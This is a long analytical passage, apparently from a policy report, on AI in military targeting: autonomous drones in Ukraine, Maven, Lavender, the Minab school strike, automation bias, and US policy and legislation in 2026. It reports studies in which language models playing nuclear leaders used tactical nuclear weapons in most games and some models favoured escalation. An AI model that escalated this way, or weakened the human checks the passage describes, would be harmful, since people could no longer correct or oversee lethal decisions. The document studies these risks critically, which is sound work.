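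Some mistakes would happen even if the software classified every object correctly. ZIR's software can recognise infantry, trucks, minivans and civilian cars, according to CSIS. Soldiers in Ukraine often travel in ordinary vans, and civilians drive vehicles that once belonged to the army. Whether a van is a lawful target depends on who is using it and for what, which its shape does not show.

How often the software picks a wrong target also depends heavily on the number of civilian vehicles in the area. Suppose it correctly identifies 95 per cent of military trucks and mistakes 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for them. On a stretch of front with 20 military trucks and 5 civilian vehicles, it would pick out 19 military trucks and, on average, 0.1 civilian vehicles. In a town with 5 military trucks and 500 civilian vehicles, the same software would pick out about 5 military trucks and 10 civilian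 vehicles, so about two thirds of its choices would be wrong. A commander therefore cannot judge from a good test result alone whether a drone is safe to send into a particular area.

Soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight are the hardest case. The law forbids attacking them, but in a picture they may look much like other infantry. Raised hands and a white cloth are fairly easy to recognise on a clear day at close range, but a man lying still could be wounded, dead or aiming a rifle. Kokhanovskyy said of the test near Bakhmut that everything the drones found in the area "will be dead". The drones had no video link, so nobody could have accepted a surrender.

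### Can a drone that sees its target give people more control?

Supporters of onboard recognition can fairly compare it with the weapons an army would use instead. An unguided artillery shell fired from long range may land a hundred metres or more from its aim point, and nobody can redirect it. ZIR's maker says the system is accurate to about 90 centimetres and can hit vehicles moving at up to 64 kilometres an hour. Even if the real error is several times larger, a small warhead that lands near the intended vehicle endangers fewer people than a salvo of shells. If jamming cuts the link after a pilot has marked a target, a drone with terminal guidance is also more likely to carry out the pilot's decision than one that crashes out of control.

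This argument is convincing for tracking a marked target, because a person still chooses the object and the effects match that choice more closely. It is weaker when the software chooses, because hitting an object accurately does not help if it is the wrong object.

A drone with a camera could also abort its own attack, for example if a truck has left since the commander approved the strike. Infrared cameras can help too. The one on a reconnaissance drone made by the American company Skydio lets operators judge whether somebody has used a vehicle recently or abandoned it. But a drone will abort only for reasons its designers have programmed it to recognise. Published accounts of the code in the Zaporizhzhia drones describe objects to attack but no signs, such as a crowd, that should make the drone abort.

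On a stretch of front that civilians have left, even a drone that searches an area for targets may cause less destruction than a barrage on the same area. In both cases the commander has approved a zone and accepted that anyone in it may die, but the drone attacks only things that resemble its targets. The searching drone compares much less favourably with a fibre-optic drone, whose pilot could see a wounded soldier or a family in a van.

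More accurate weapons can do more harm in total if their low cost leads an army to attack more often. Suppose 4 per cent of artillery attacks harm a civilian, and drones halve that rate. If an army then makes 500 drone attacks instead of 100 artillery attacks, the number that harm civilians rises from 4 to 10.

To settle the argument, researchers would need records of individual attacks showing what the commander approved, what the weapon hit, whom it harmed and how often it aborted. They would also need to compare autonomous drones, piloted drones and artillery against similar targets in similar places, under similar jamming. Hit rates are not enough, because a strike on the wrong van still counts as a hit. Developers could also publish how often their software mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones, and how it responds to people who surrender.

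An army would need records of about 2,300 attacks with each of two weapons to tell reliably whether one harms civilians in 2 per cent of attacks and the other in 1 per cent. The 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that Ukraine began buying in 2024 would have been enough if units had recorded the results consistently.

According to Small Wars Journal, drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations harder to prove and easier to deny. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that once a drone is out of contact, only what people did before launch can count towards their legal liability. An army could reduce both problems by sending a second drone to film a sample of the attacks as they happen. Near Bakhmut, the piloted drones arrived after the attack, too late to film it.

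## Software that proposes targets to commanders, 2023–2026

The newest drones in Ukraine automate the end of an attack, while decision-support systems change an earlier part. These systems analyse data and propose targets or plans for a person to approve. The weapon then used may be an ordinary missile, which American policy does not treat as autonomous because a person still selects the target. But the software influences which targets the person considers, what they learn about each one and how long they have to decide.

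### From sensor data to a choice on a screen

The best-documented of these systems is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how operators use the system to find and attack targets. The system puts data from many sensors on one map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around each possible target. When the operator selects a target, the system ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could attack it and shows each one's distance, time to strike and fuel needs. The operator picks an option, sends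 the order and watches the result. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

The software can also use language models to answer questions about documents, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. Staff can build assistants for particular jobs without writing code. An official at the American agency that handles satellite imagery told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

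A good display can help people understand more. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and only 3 per cent analysing it. The captain of USS Vincennes might have held fire in 1988 if one of the large displays had shown that the airliner was climbing. But each simplification of what a display shows also omits some information.

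| Step | What the software does | What the user may not see |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | Puts reports from different sensors on one map | That two reports repeat the same old source |
| Detecting | Draws a box around a possible target | How unsure the model was, and what it missed |
| Ranking | Puts the most important candidates first | Why others are further down the list |
| Matching | Recommends a weapon | A slower option that would do less harm |
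| Summarising | Condenses reports and drafts a plan | Caveats in the originals, or a claim that no report supports |

Suppose an analyst wrote in 2015 that a building was "probably a barracks". The database has a field for the type of building but none for how certain the analyst was, so somebody enters "barracks". In 2026, the map marks the building with the same red symbol as a rocket launcher that a drone filmed that morning. A language model then summarises the map and lists two military targets in the area. The software has worked as designed, but the two targets now look equally certain to the commander.

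Designers can put some of this back, for example by showing the age of the evidence beside each symbol and linking to the original report. They can't show everything, because the software is meant to spare people from reading it all. The display also differs from user to user. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists building individual displays among the six basic functions of these systems. An air defender might see only approaching aircraft and the units that could intercept them. That is sensible, but two people who are supposed to check each other may be looking at different information.

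### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The Israeli army has used a system called the Gospel to propose buildings and other structures to attack. Aviv Kochavi, who led the armed forces until January 2023, said that Israel used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said that during the 2021 fighting the new system produced 100 in a day, and that the army attacked half of them. The army says the Gospel only makes recommendations, which an analyst then has to check.

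The claims about Lavender, which deals with people, are more serious. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 that Lavender rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. At its peak it had marked up to 37,000 people. His sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said that early in the war the army let them treat these ratings almost as orders. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The army had reportedly checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 10 per cent were wrong.

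If that rate held for all 37,000 names on the list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. At 20 seconds per name, officers could have approved the whole list in about 206 working hours, or between eight and nine days with one officer on duty around the clock. Checking only a person's sex would have caught very few of the mistakes, because most of the people such a system would wrongly mark are also men.

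The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. It also denied having a policy of killing large numbers of people in their homes.

In both accounts, software compiles intelligence about individuals, and people approve the attacks. The accounts differ over how much those people checked. They could both be partly true, because the army's statement describes its rules, while the officers describe what they say they did. The officers are anonymous but claim first-hand experience, and the army has not published records that could be used to check their claims, such as how long analysts spent on each name and how many they rejected.

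The officers also said that the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. If so, people set that limit and chose how high a rating had to be before somebody became a target. Control had moved to these earlier decisions, which applied to thousands of attacks. A person approving a single strike in 20 seconds could do little to correct those decisions.

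### Maven in exercises

The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven in exercises called Scarlet Dragon, where soldiers practise finding, choosing and attacking targets, first in simulations and eventually with live rounds. The first trial, in August 2020, did not go especially well, but the developers worked beside the soldiers and improved the software in 90-day cycles. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a CSET study based on interviews and a visit to one exercise, reports that a cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the American targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had the support of more than 2,000 staff.

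The comparison measures efficiency but shows little about mistakes, and no civilians live near practice targets. The exercises do provide some evidence that soldiers won't simply accept whatever the software proposes. When changing weather made an algorithm less accurate, soldiers noticed and had the developers improve it, and operators sometimes switched algorithms off. But they had unusually good conditions for this, with time to learn the software's weaknesses and engineers in the room.

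Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour. Probasco describes this as "choosing and dismissing targets", so not every decision leads to an attack. The study does not say that a cell of 20 would make all 1,000, but putting its two figures together gives an idea of the pace:

20 people × 3,600 seconds / 1,000 decisions = 72 seconds per decision

This assumes that everyone works without a break and that one person handles each decision alone. If two people have to agree, each gets 36 seconds. A single commander approving all 1,000 would get 3.6 seconds for each. One step in the exercises already comes close to this speed. A "target pass", which hands a target on for attack, can take less than a minute, according to C4ISRNET.

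In 72 seconds, a trained person can compare the yellow box with the image inside it, read the date of the latest picture, see whether the place is on a list of protected sites, check the map for friendly troops, and read an estimate of civilian harm if one is provided. They can't get a new picture from a drone that is somewhere else, ask the analyst who first identified the building, watch long enough to learn who goes in and out, or make their own estimate of civilian harm.

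A 72-second check can be enough if staff have already spent weeks studying an air-defence radar, estimated the harm from striking it and filmed it within the past hour. The last person to check then only has to confirm that nothing has changed. The same check would be far too short for a building that software proposed a minute ago.

The average can also hide a sensible division of time. Suppose the staff dismiss 900 of the 1,000 candidates in 20 seconds each because they are obviously tractors or wrecks. That takes 5 of the 20 available working hours and leaves 9 minutes for each of the other 100. So a high number of decisions doesn't prove that people are careless. It matters how they handle the difficult candidates and whether the software can identify them.

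### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before the system. That is an average of one every 86 seconds. Many staff shared the work and had verified at least some of the targets before the war, so nobody had to assess a new target from scratch every 86 seconds. But if one officer had approved them all in turn, the pace would have been close to the exercise goal of 72 seconds.

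Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May that the department had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting at Central Command from weeks to hours. In written testimony, Stanley (2026) said Maven's tools "amplify human judgment". Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, had confirmed in March that his forces were using a variety of AI tools, and wrote that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

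Press reports said that Maven's users had access to Anthropic's language model, Claude, although people briefed on the matter told The New York Times (2026) that Claude "does not directly create targets". According to Just Security, the Pentagon stated in a June court filing, part of a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI, that a government version of xAI's language model, Grok, had contributed to Maven workflows behind strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours. "Contributed to workflows" could mean anything from summarising reports to suggesting the order of attacks.

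Members of Congress also knew little about how AI was being used. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* quotes Rob Wittman, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, who was confident that a human was in the loop. He was very probably right, but having a person in the loop does not show how much that person checked.

### The strike on the Minab school

In the first hour of the war, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian harm, counts at least 157 people killed and at least 95 wounded. A fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council also counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and in September found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime.

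Accounts of the UN report cite different crimes. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) quotes a finding that the attack was indiscriminate, while *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) quotes a finding that the United States directed an attack at a civilian object. Neither crime depends on whether people used software to choose the target.

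The school stood on the same block as buildings of the Revolutionary Guards' navy, and its site had once belonged to their base. According to people briefed on the Pentagon's inquiry, who spoke to The New York Times for *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, the preliminary finding is that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, still labelled the building as military when it passed the data to Central Command. A letter to the defence secretary on Senator Tim Kaine's website cites public reporting that an analyst had questioned the label as early as 2019 but the military kept revalidating the site as a target. The school had a website and years of activity online, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

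In March, Central Command declined to tell The Washington Post (2026) whether AI had been involved in the attack. Investigators gave Central Command their findings in April, but an official quoted by Egypt Independent said that the failures went back years and needed further study. Cooper told Congress on 19 May that the investigation was nearly finished and that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a Revolutionary Guards base. By late October the Pentagon had not published the findings or set a publication date, so no published American finding establishes what part AI played, if any.

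Public knowledge of AI's role comes from people involved in the Pentagon's review who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, whose investigation EconoTimes summarises. They said that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility, that Maven included it among the sites it recommended for the first day, and that some staff at Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Maven had cut work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. Bloomberg did not report that software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, believes that a person made the final decision.

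Three of CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts that the intelligence was old and needed rechecking, and that officials ignored these alerts for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

If both reports are right, trusting the software too much can't be the whole explanation, because someone who trusted everything on the screen would have followed the warnings as well as the recommendation. It seems more likely that people accepted the output that helped them move fast and ignored the output that would have slowed them down. The age of the data was visible, but nothing forced anyone to act on it.

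The original mistake was also a human one, made long before the war. Planners using paper lists could have attacked the same building, just as American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Software may have made it less likely that anyone would notice the mistake. An officer with a list of 50 targets might well wonder about a building on the edge of a base and look it up, but with 1,000 targets on the first day and a ranked recommendation for each, fewer people had a reason to look closely at any one of them. The Pentagon's full findings could show whether this happened, particularly if they include who opened the school's file before the strike and for how long.

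### Is a person's approval enough?

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions people make with AI. Critics at the hearing warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This differs from the usual complaint about autonomous weapons because it concerns attacks that a person approved.

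Experiments partly support the witnesses. In the largest, published in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants gave a first answer, and some could then change it after receiving advice from either a human analyst or an AI.

Participants who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short course on a new system might therefore move military operators from healthy doubt to misplaced confidence. But the participants were members of the public who had nothing at stake, so the study is better evidence about how knowledge affects trust than about how often an officer would accept a bad target.

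*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports two experiments designed to make the stakes feel real. Several hundred volunteers saw a quick series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the pictures again without its mark and made an initial choice about whether to fire a missile at it. A robot gave them random advice before they made a final choice. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answer in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent before the advice to about 50 per cent afterwards, which is no better than chance.

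The task was deliberately hard, and the volunteers were not soldiers. They also had no way to find out that the robot was useless, whereas the soldiers in Scarlet Dragon could see when an algorithm was getting worse. Together, these results suggest that people rely too much on software when they are unsure themselves and cannot test it, which is largely the position of an officer who has 72 seconds to assess an unfamiliar building.

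Research with serving personnel has focused more on speed than on reliance. In 2025 the US Air Force had teams of battle managers compete with AI at drawing up courses of action. Major General Robert Claude said in September that the software had produced ten in about ten seconds, while the people took about 16 minutes to produce three. Not all of the software's plans were workable, so he expected people to have to check them for the foreseeable future. If checking a plan properly takes five minutes, checking ten takes 50 minutes, about three times as long as the people took to write their own. At that rate, staff would save time only if they skipped most of the plans, checked them less carefully or had a faster way to find the bad ones.

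### Language models as planners

A language model that plans has more influence than one that summarises, because it frames the problem. It may propose three ways to stop an enemy brigade without mentioning that the brigade is withdrawing. When the model works as an agent, carrying out a series of steps by itself, it may also choose which databases to search and which results to keep. The commander then sees only the result of many small choices that nobody made deliberately. This could create the "illusion" of a human decision that the British ministry described in 2018.

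Models also differ in what they recommend. Benjamin Jensen and colleagues at CSIS (2025) tested seven models on 400 expert-written foreign-policy scenarios and found that some were considerably more likely than others to recommend escalation. The Pentagon has used at least two models with Maven, and in 2026 it ordered its suppliers to stop using one of them, Claude, after a dispute with Anthropic. If a headquarters replaces one model with another, its plans may become more or less aggressive even if the commander's instructions stay the same. Few officers would notice unless somebody ran the same scenarios through both models.

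Kenneth Payne of King's College London (2026) had three language models play the leaders of nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games. This shows that a model can reason fluently about deterrence and still reach a conclusion that most governments would want somebody to stop. The same models might act differently as advisers to a real staff, where lives would be at stake and people could overrule them. Newer models may also behave differently.

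Such behaviour would matter less if the model only drafted routine plans. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest using decision-support systems to resupply artillery with ammunition and to shorten the 72 hours that American forces need to plan a day of air missions. A mistake in a delivery schedule is usually easy to spot and correct. Air planning is closer to the use of force, and a shorter cycle leaves lawyers and intelligence staff less time to review the targets.

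### Can such software protect civilians?

Supporters of these systems can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that people made terrible targeting mistakes long before AI. One was the American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention alongside the Belgrade bombing. Software doesn't get tired, and it can compare every site on a list with new satellite pictures, maps of schools and public websites, which no staff could do by hand for 1,000 sites. The person who approves the attack still makes the decision and has better information.

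Central Command seems to have drawn this conclusion from Minab. It has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Searching for the school's name or checking its website might have been enough to raise the alarm, and both are easy to automate.

How much a second check of a target list helps depends on whether it is independent. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains ten that have become civilian. A check that uses new images and catches 80 per cent of those ten leaves two. But if the checking software reads the same database that produced the list, it will confirm the old labels and may leave all ten, and the second approval will make people more confident in them. A bill that three members of the House introduced in July 2026 would require commanders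 to verify AI-generated targets with a source other than AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This would prevent commanders from relying only on one AI program to verify another's output. It would not have been enough at Minab if the other source had been the Defense Intelligence Agency's old record, which people had revalidated without AI.

Good checks need not take much time. If software flagged 100 of the 1,000 targets as doubtful and each took a person half an hour to investigate, the work would take 50 hours, or two and a half hours for a cell of 20. Commanders nearly always have that much time in a planned opening attack. In a fast fight they may not, and they might then have to leave the doubtful targets alone.

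The alerts CNN's sources described show that a flag alone is not reliable. The system could instead hold any order to attack a flagged site until a named person has looked at new evidence and recorded why the site is still a military target. Officers under pressure could still write a careless justification, but they would have to open the file, and investigators would know who they were.

The reply is weakest on how armed forces use the time they save. Maven could give the same staff much more time to examine each target, but official accounts, such as the British Army's of ASGARD, mostly emphasize smaller staffs and more targets. Bloomberg's sources described software that cut work on the target list to minutes in a headquarters where the civilian-harm specialists did not assess the school. A few of the hours saved would have been enough to assess it.

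## New rules and commands in 2026

The Pentagon spent 2026 trying to put AI into service faster, while Congress considered writing some limits on it into law. By early December the department had a new AI strategy, a revised targeting doctrine and plans for a command devoted to autonomous warfare. The White House had also ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09 by early September, but there was still no public sign of one.

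### The January strategy

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued its AI strategy on 9 January. In it, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth orders the armed forces to become "AI-first" and starts seven projects to lead this change. One of them, Swarm Forge, brings elite units and technology companies together to try out new ways of fighting with AI. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for work ranging "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

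Hegseth wants soldiers to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute, and the strategy lists testing and certification among the possible obstacles. It also states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy does not define "alignment", which in AI research means getting a system to pursue what people intend.

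The strategy never mentions Directive 3000.09. Because the directive is a departmental policy, not a statute, the board could apparently waive some of its testing rules. Nothing in the strategy shows that Hegseth intended this, but he made no exception for weapons. The 30-day goal is fairly harmless for software that summarises reports, but if a model helps to recognise targets, a new version every few weeks would leave testers little time to find out what had changed.

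Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) criticises the strategy for omitting the ethical use of AI, and warns that commanders may now reinterpret or ignore the older rules. The article misstates the directive's standard as "meaningful human control". The actual standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is vaguer, and the warning applies to it at least as well.

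Hegseth also gave the department 180 days to make its contracts for AI services permit "any lawful use". Suppliers could then no longer forbid uses that the law allows.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The demand for unrestricted use soon led to a public fight with Anthropic, the maker of Claude and already a military supplier. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. The company wanted to keep its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

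On 26 February Amodei refused to drop the safeguards. On weapons, he argued that AI is not yet reliable enough to power them without a person in ultimate control, according to DW, which also reports that officials had threatened to use a Cold War law to force the company to comply. The Pentagon said it had no intention of removing people from targeting decisions. It offered new contract language, but Anthropic objected that the "legalese" would let the military disregard the safeguards at will, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026).

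Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed less about weapons than their quarrel suggests. Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons because AI was not yet reliable enough, and the Pentagon said it did not plan to use AI for them. But an "any lawful use" clause would have left the Pentagon free to change its plans, because American policy allows autonomous weapons if senior officials approve them. The two sides may also have meant different things by "fully autonomous", a term the directive does not define.

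The government's best argument was that a company that can withdraw its software, or add conditions later, could interfere with a military operation that elected leaders had ordered. In court in May, the government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer answered that a government that does not trust a supplier can simply stop buying from it.

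The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that also threatened its business with other military contractors. Anthropic sued in March, and the courts disagreed.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| March | A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation |
| April | An appeals court in Washington declined to suspend it while the case went on |
| August | The California judge, Rita Lin, ruled it unlawful |
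| September | A senior Pentagon official said that it still applied |

Lin wrote in her August ruling that invoking national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The separate case in Washington may explain why the Pentagon felt able to keep the label. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the April decision in that case left the label in place. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* quotes Under Secretary Emil Michael.

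Lin's ruling depended on whether the government had punished a company for its views. It did not decide whether language models are reliable enough for weapons, or how much control a person must have over them. A supplier's contract also offers weak protection for human control, because the military can switch to a supplier with fewer objections.

### The June memorandum

On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires yearly reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September. Unless the Pentagon has issued an update without announcing it, the 2023 version still applies.

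The memorandum gives little detail about what should change. It calls for "controllable" AI, which it defines by the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action as needed. Applied strictly to weapons, this rule would be demanding, because nobody can monitor or correct a drone that has lost its radio link. But the memorandum also orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, and the Pentagon could cite either passage.

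Its section on accountability makes commanders "at every level of command" responsible for protecting civil liberties and privacy, but not for mistaken attacks. The influence of the Anthropic dispute is clearer in the rules for companies. Contracts or other measures must ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. With limited exceptions, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy.

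Later in June, Bloomberg reported on a revised American doctrine for choosing targets. According to a summary by the Russian news site Life.ru, the doctrine gives AI a more important role in future targeting. The site claims in its headline that the Pentagon will entrust AI with choosing targets, but its summary does not support that. A more important role could also mean that software proposes more of the targets and people still approve them.

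CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the new directive should define autonomous weapons to include any software that can select and attack targets without further human intervention, even if the software only commands other machines. Under a narrower definition, a program could pick a target and send its coordinates to an ordinary missile. A reviewer who looked only at the missile would find no autonomy, because the missile did not select the target.

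The wider definition would still exclude software like Maven as long as a person approves each target, even hurriedly. Just Security raises a similar problem with AI agents that plan and carry out several steps by themselves, because it is unclear where they fit in the Pentagon's categories. CSIS also wants the United States to start experimenting now because, it says, Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. But the same paper says nobody has yet fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, so the case is less urgent than it sounds.

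### Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon also changed who is in charge of its drones. In July, Hegseth created a single manager for uncrewed systems who reports directly to senior leaders, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, described in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) as the military's twelfth combatant command. Combatant commands are the large headquarters, such as Central Command, that direct American forces in a region or a type of operation.

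A team called Project Agincourt is setting it up. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes the team's memo of 30 November, which sets these dates:

| Date | Task |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the armed forces and directions on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Discuss the command's powers with Congress |
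| 7 January 2027 | Send the president a nominee for commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Begin operating |

A new combatant command of this kind needs authority from Congress. The memo adds that if Congress does not act, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has.

The command could improve human control if it taught officers in every service when to trust autonomous weapons and made units share their mistakes. Each service now does much of this separately. However, the mission statement that Vincent quotes is about building cheap uncrewed forces quickly and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more to stop a drone than the drone costs. It does not mention human judgement. If the command's leaders measure success by the number of drones in service, they will see training and careful testing as delays.

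### What the Senate committee would require

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the yearly defence bill. But it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The text mostly follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and includes much of another by Senator Mark Kelly.

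| Matter | Directive of 2023 | Committee's text |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Policy that the Pentagon can revise or waive | Law |
| Standard | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | The same, plus "ultimate human responsibility" |
| Supervision | Autonomous weapons may work unsupervised if officials approve them | Systems must allow an operator to supervise |
| Stopping an attack | A weapon must break off or seek instructions if it cannot finish within set limits | Systems must let a person intervene or end the attack, and must have a fail-safe for manual control |
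| Records | Relevant staff must be able to audit the technology | Systems must record the data and logic behind the choice of targets |

The first row may matter most, because the Barrier Removal Board can waive only requirements that are not in a statute. If the review process became law, neither the board nor a new directive could abolish it. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) write in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Kelly's amendment would effectively override the update that Trump ordered. That is probably too strong, because a law would override a new directive only where the two conflict, and a directive could still define "appropriate" loosely.

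The rows on supervision and stopping an attack would add the most for the operator, but their effect depends on the final wording. A drone with a radio "allows" supervision at takeoff, but the operator can no longer supervise it if hills or jamming cut the link. Lawyers could read the rule as requiring a suitable design, which the drone has, or as requiring a working link throughout the attack, which would ban most of the weapons that armed forces want for jammed areas. Congress could settle this by stating what a weapon must do when it loses contact.

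Like the promise about Replicator, "ultimate human responsibility" is weaker than it sounds, because a commander can be responsible for an attack without having chosen its targets.

The committee would also require the Pentagon to collect reports of failures and near misses, and would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It did not adopt a proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting. The Pentagon's independent testing office would have to check that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds. Unless Congress restores the money, the office would have far fewer people to do the added testing.

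The committee sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against it, despite his own amendment, because of the bill's cost and the war with Iran. Before the provisions can become law, the Senate and the House must agree on one text and the president must sign it. The committee also recommended a command for robotics and autonomous systems. Project Agincourt's memo shows that at the end of November the Pentagon was still waiting for legislation on its own command.

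### Control by design

A disagreement about when a person has to exercise judgement underlies these proposals. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) makes the fullest case that the moment of attack gets too much attention. Because people design an autonomous weapon, give it a mission, and decide when and where to use it, Deveraux concludes that a person is always in control of it. He quotes Joseph Chapa, a former AI ethics officer of the US Air Force, who wrote that whether a human is in the loop "depends upon where we draw the loop".

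Deveraux finds that the directive explains how to develop an autonomous weapon but gives commanders little help using one. He proposes rules in four areas.

| Area | What he proposes |
|---|---|
| Certification | A recognised qualification for people who plan or launch such attacks, with simulated missions as part of the test |
| Authority | Division commanders or higher release the most controversial weapons; brigades or battalions may release others |
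| Restrictions | A checklist for each mission, covering flight paths, attack areas, types of target and time without human contact |
| Accountability | Expert investigations of mistakes and possibly a shared database, like the one for aircraft accidents |

These rules would be an improvement. A commander who has to write down how long a weapon may operate out of contact must at least think about it, and the directive does not require such a record. Patriot's history also supports the emphasis on training.

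The claim that people are always in control is much weaker. Deveraux wants to define the loop as everything people consider in designing and using a weapon, "precluding the possibility of a weapon not being under human control". We cannot use that definition to distinguish good control from bad. The people who designed a landmine and chose where to put it are responsible if it kills a child twenty years after a war, but they cannot direct it. By Deveraux's reasoning, the army would still control the mine because people made those earlier decisions.

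Deveraux also wants policy to state that a trained and certified staff satisfies the standard of human judgement by properly planning a lawful attack. He relies on Robert Work, who proposed in a CNAS paper (2021) that the standard is met if the use of a weapon is "tied directly to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack". Whether planning meets that test depends largely on how "directly" is interpreted, because even a careful plan can be out of date by the time the weapon arrives. The Minab strike also followed a planning process, which reportedly used out-of-date information.

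His historical examples are useful, but they show only that the Army will leave the last step to a machine when a person has already chosen a small area full of enemy vehicles. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army fired artillery shells that released small munitions, each of which searched for a vehicle below it and attacked. The munitions destroyed nearly 50 vehicles. Each searched a circle about 150 metres across, an area of roughly 0.018 square kilometres. A swarm allowed to search a 50-square-kilometre valley would cover an area about 2,800 times as large, and its search could take hours rather than moments.

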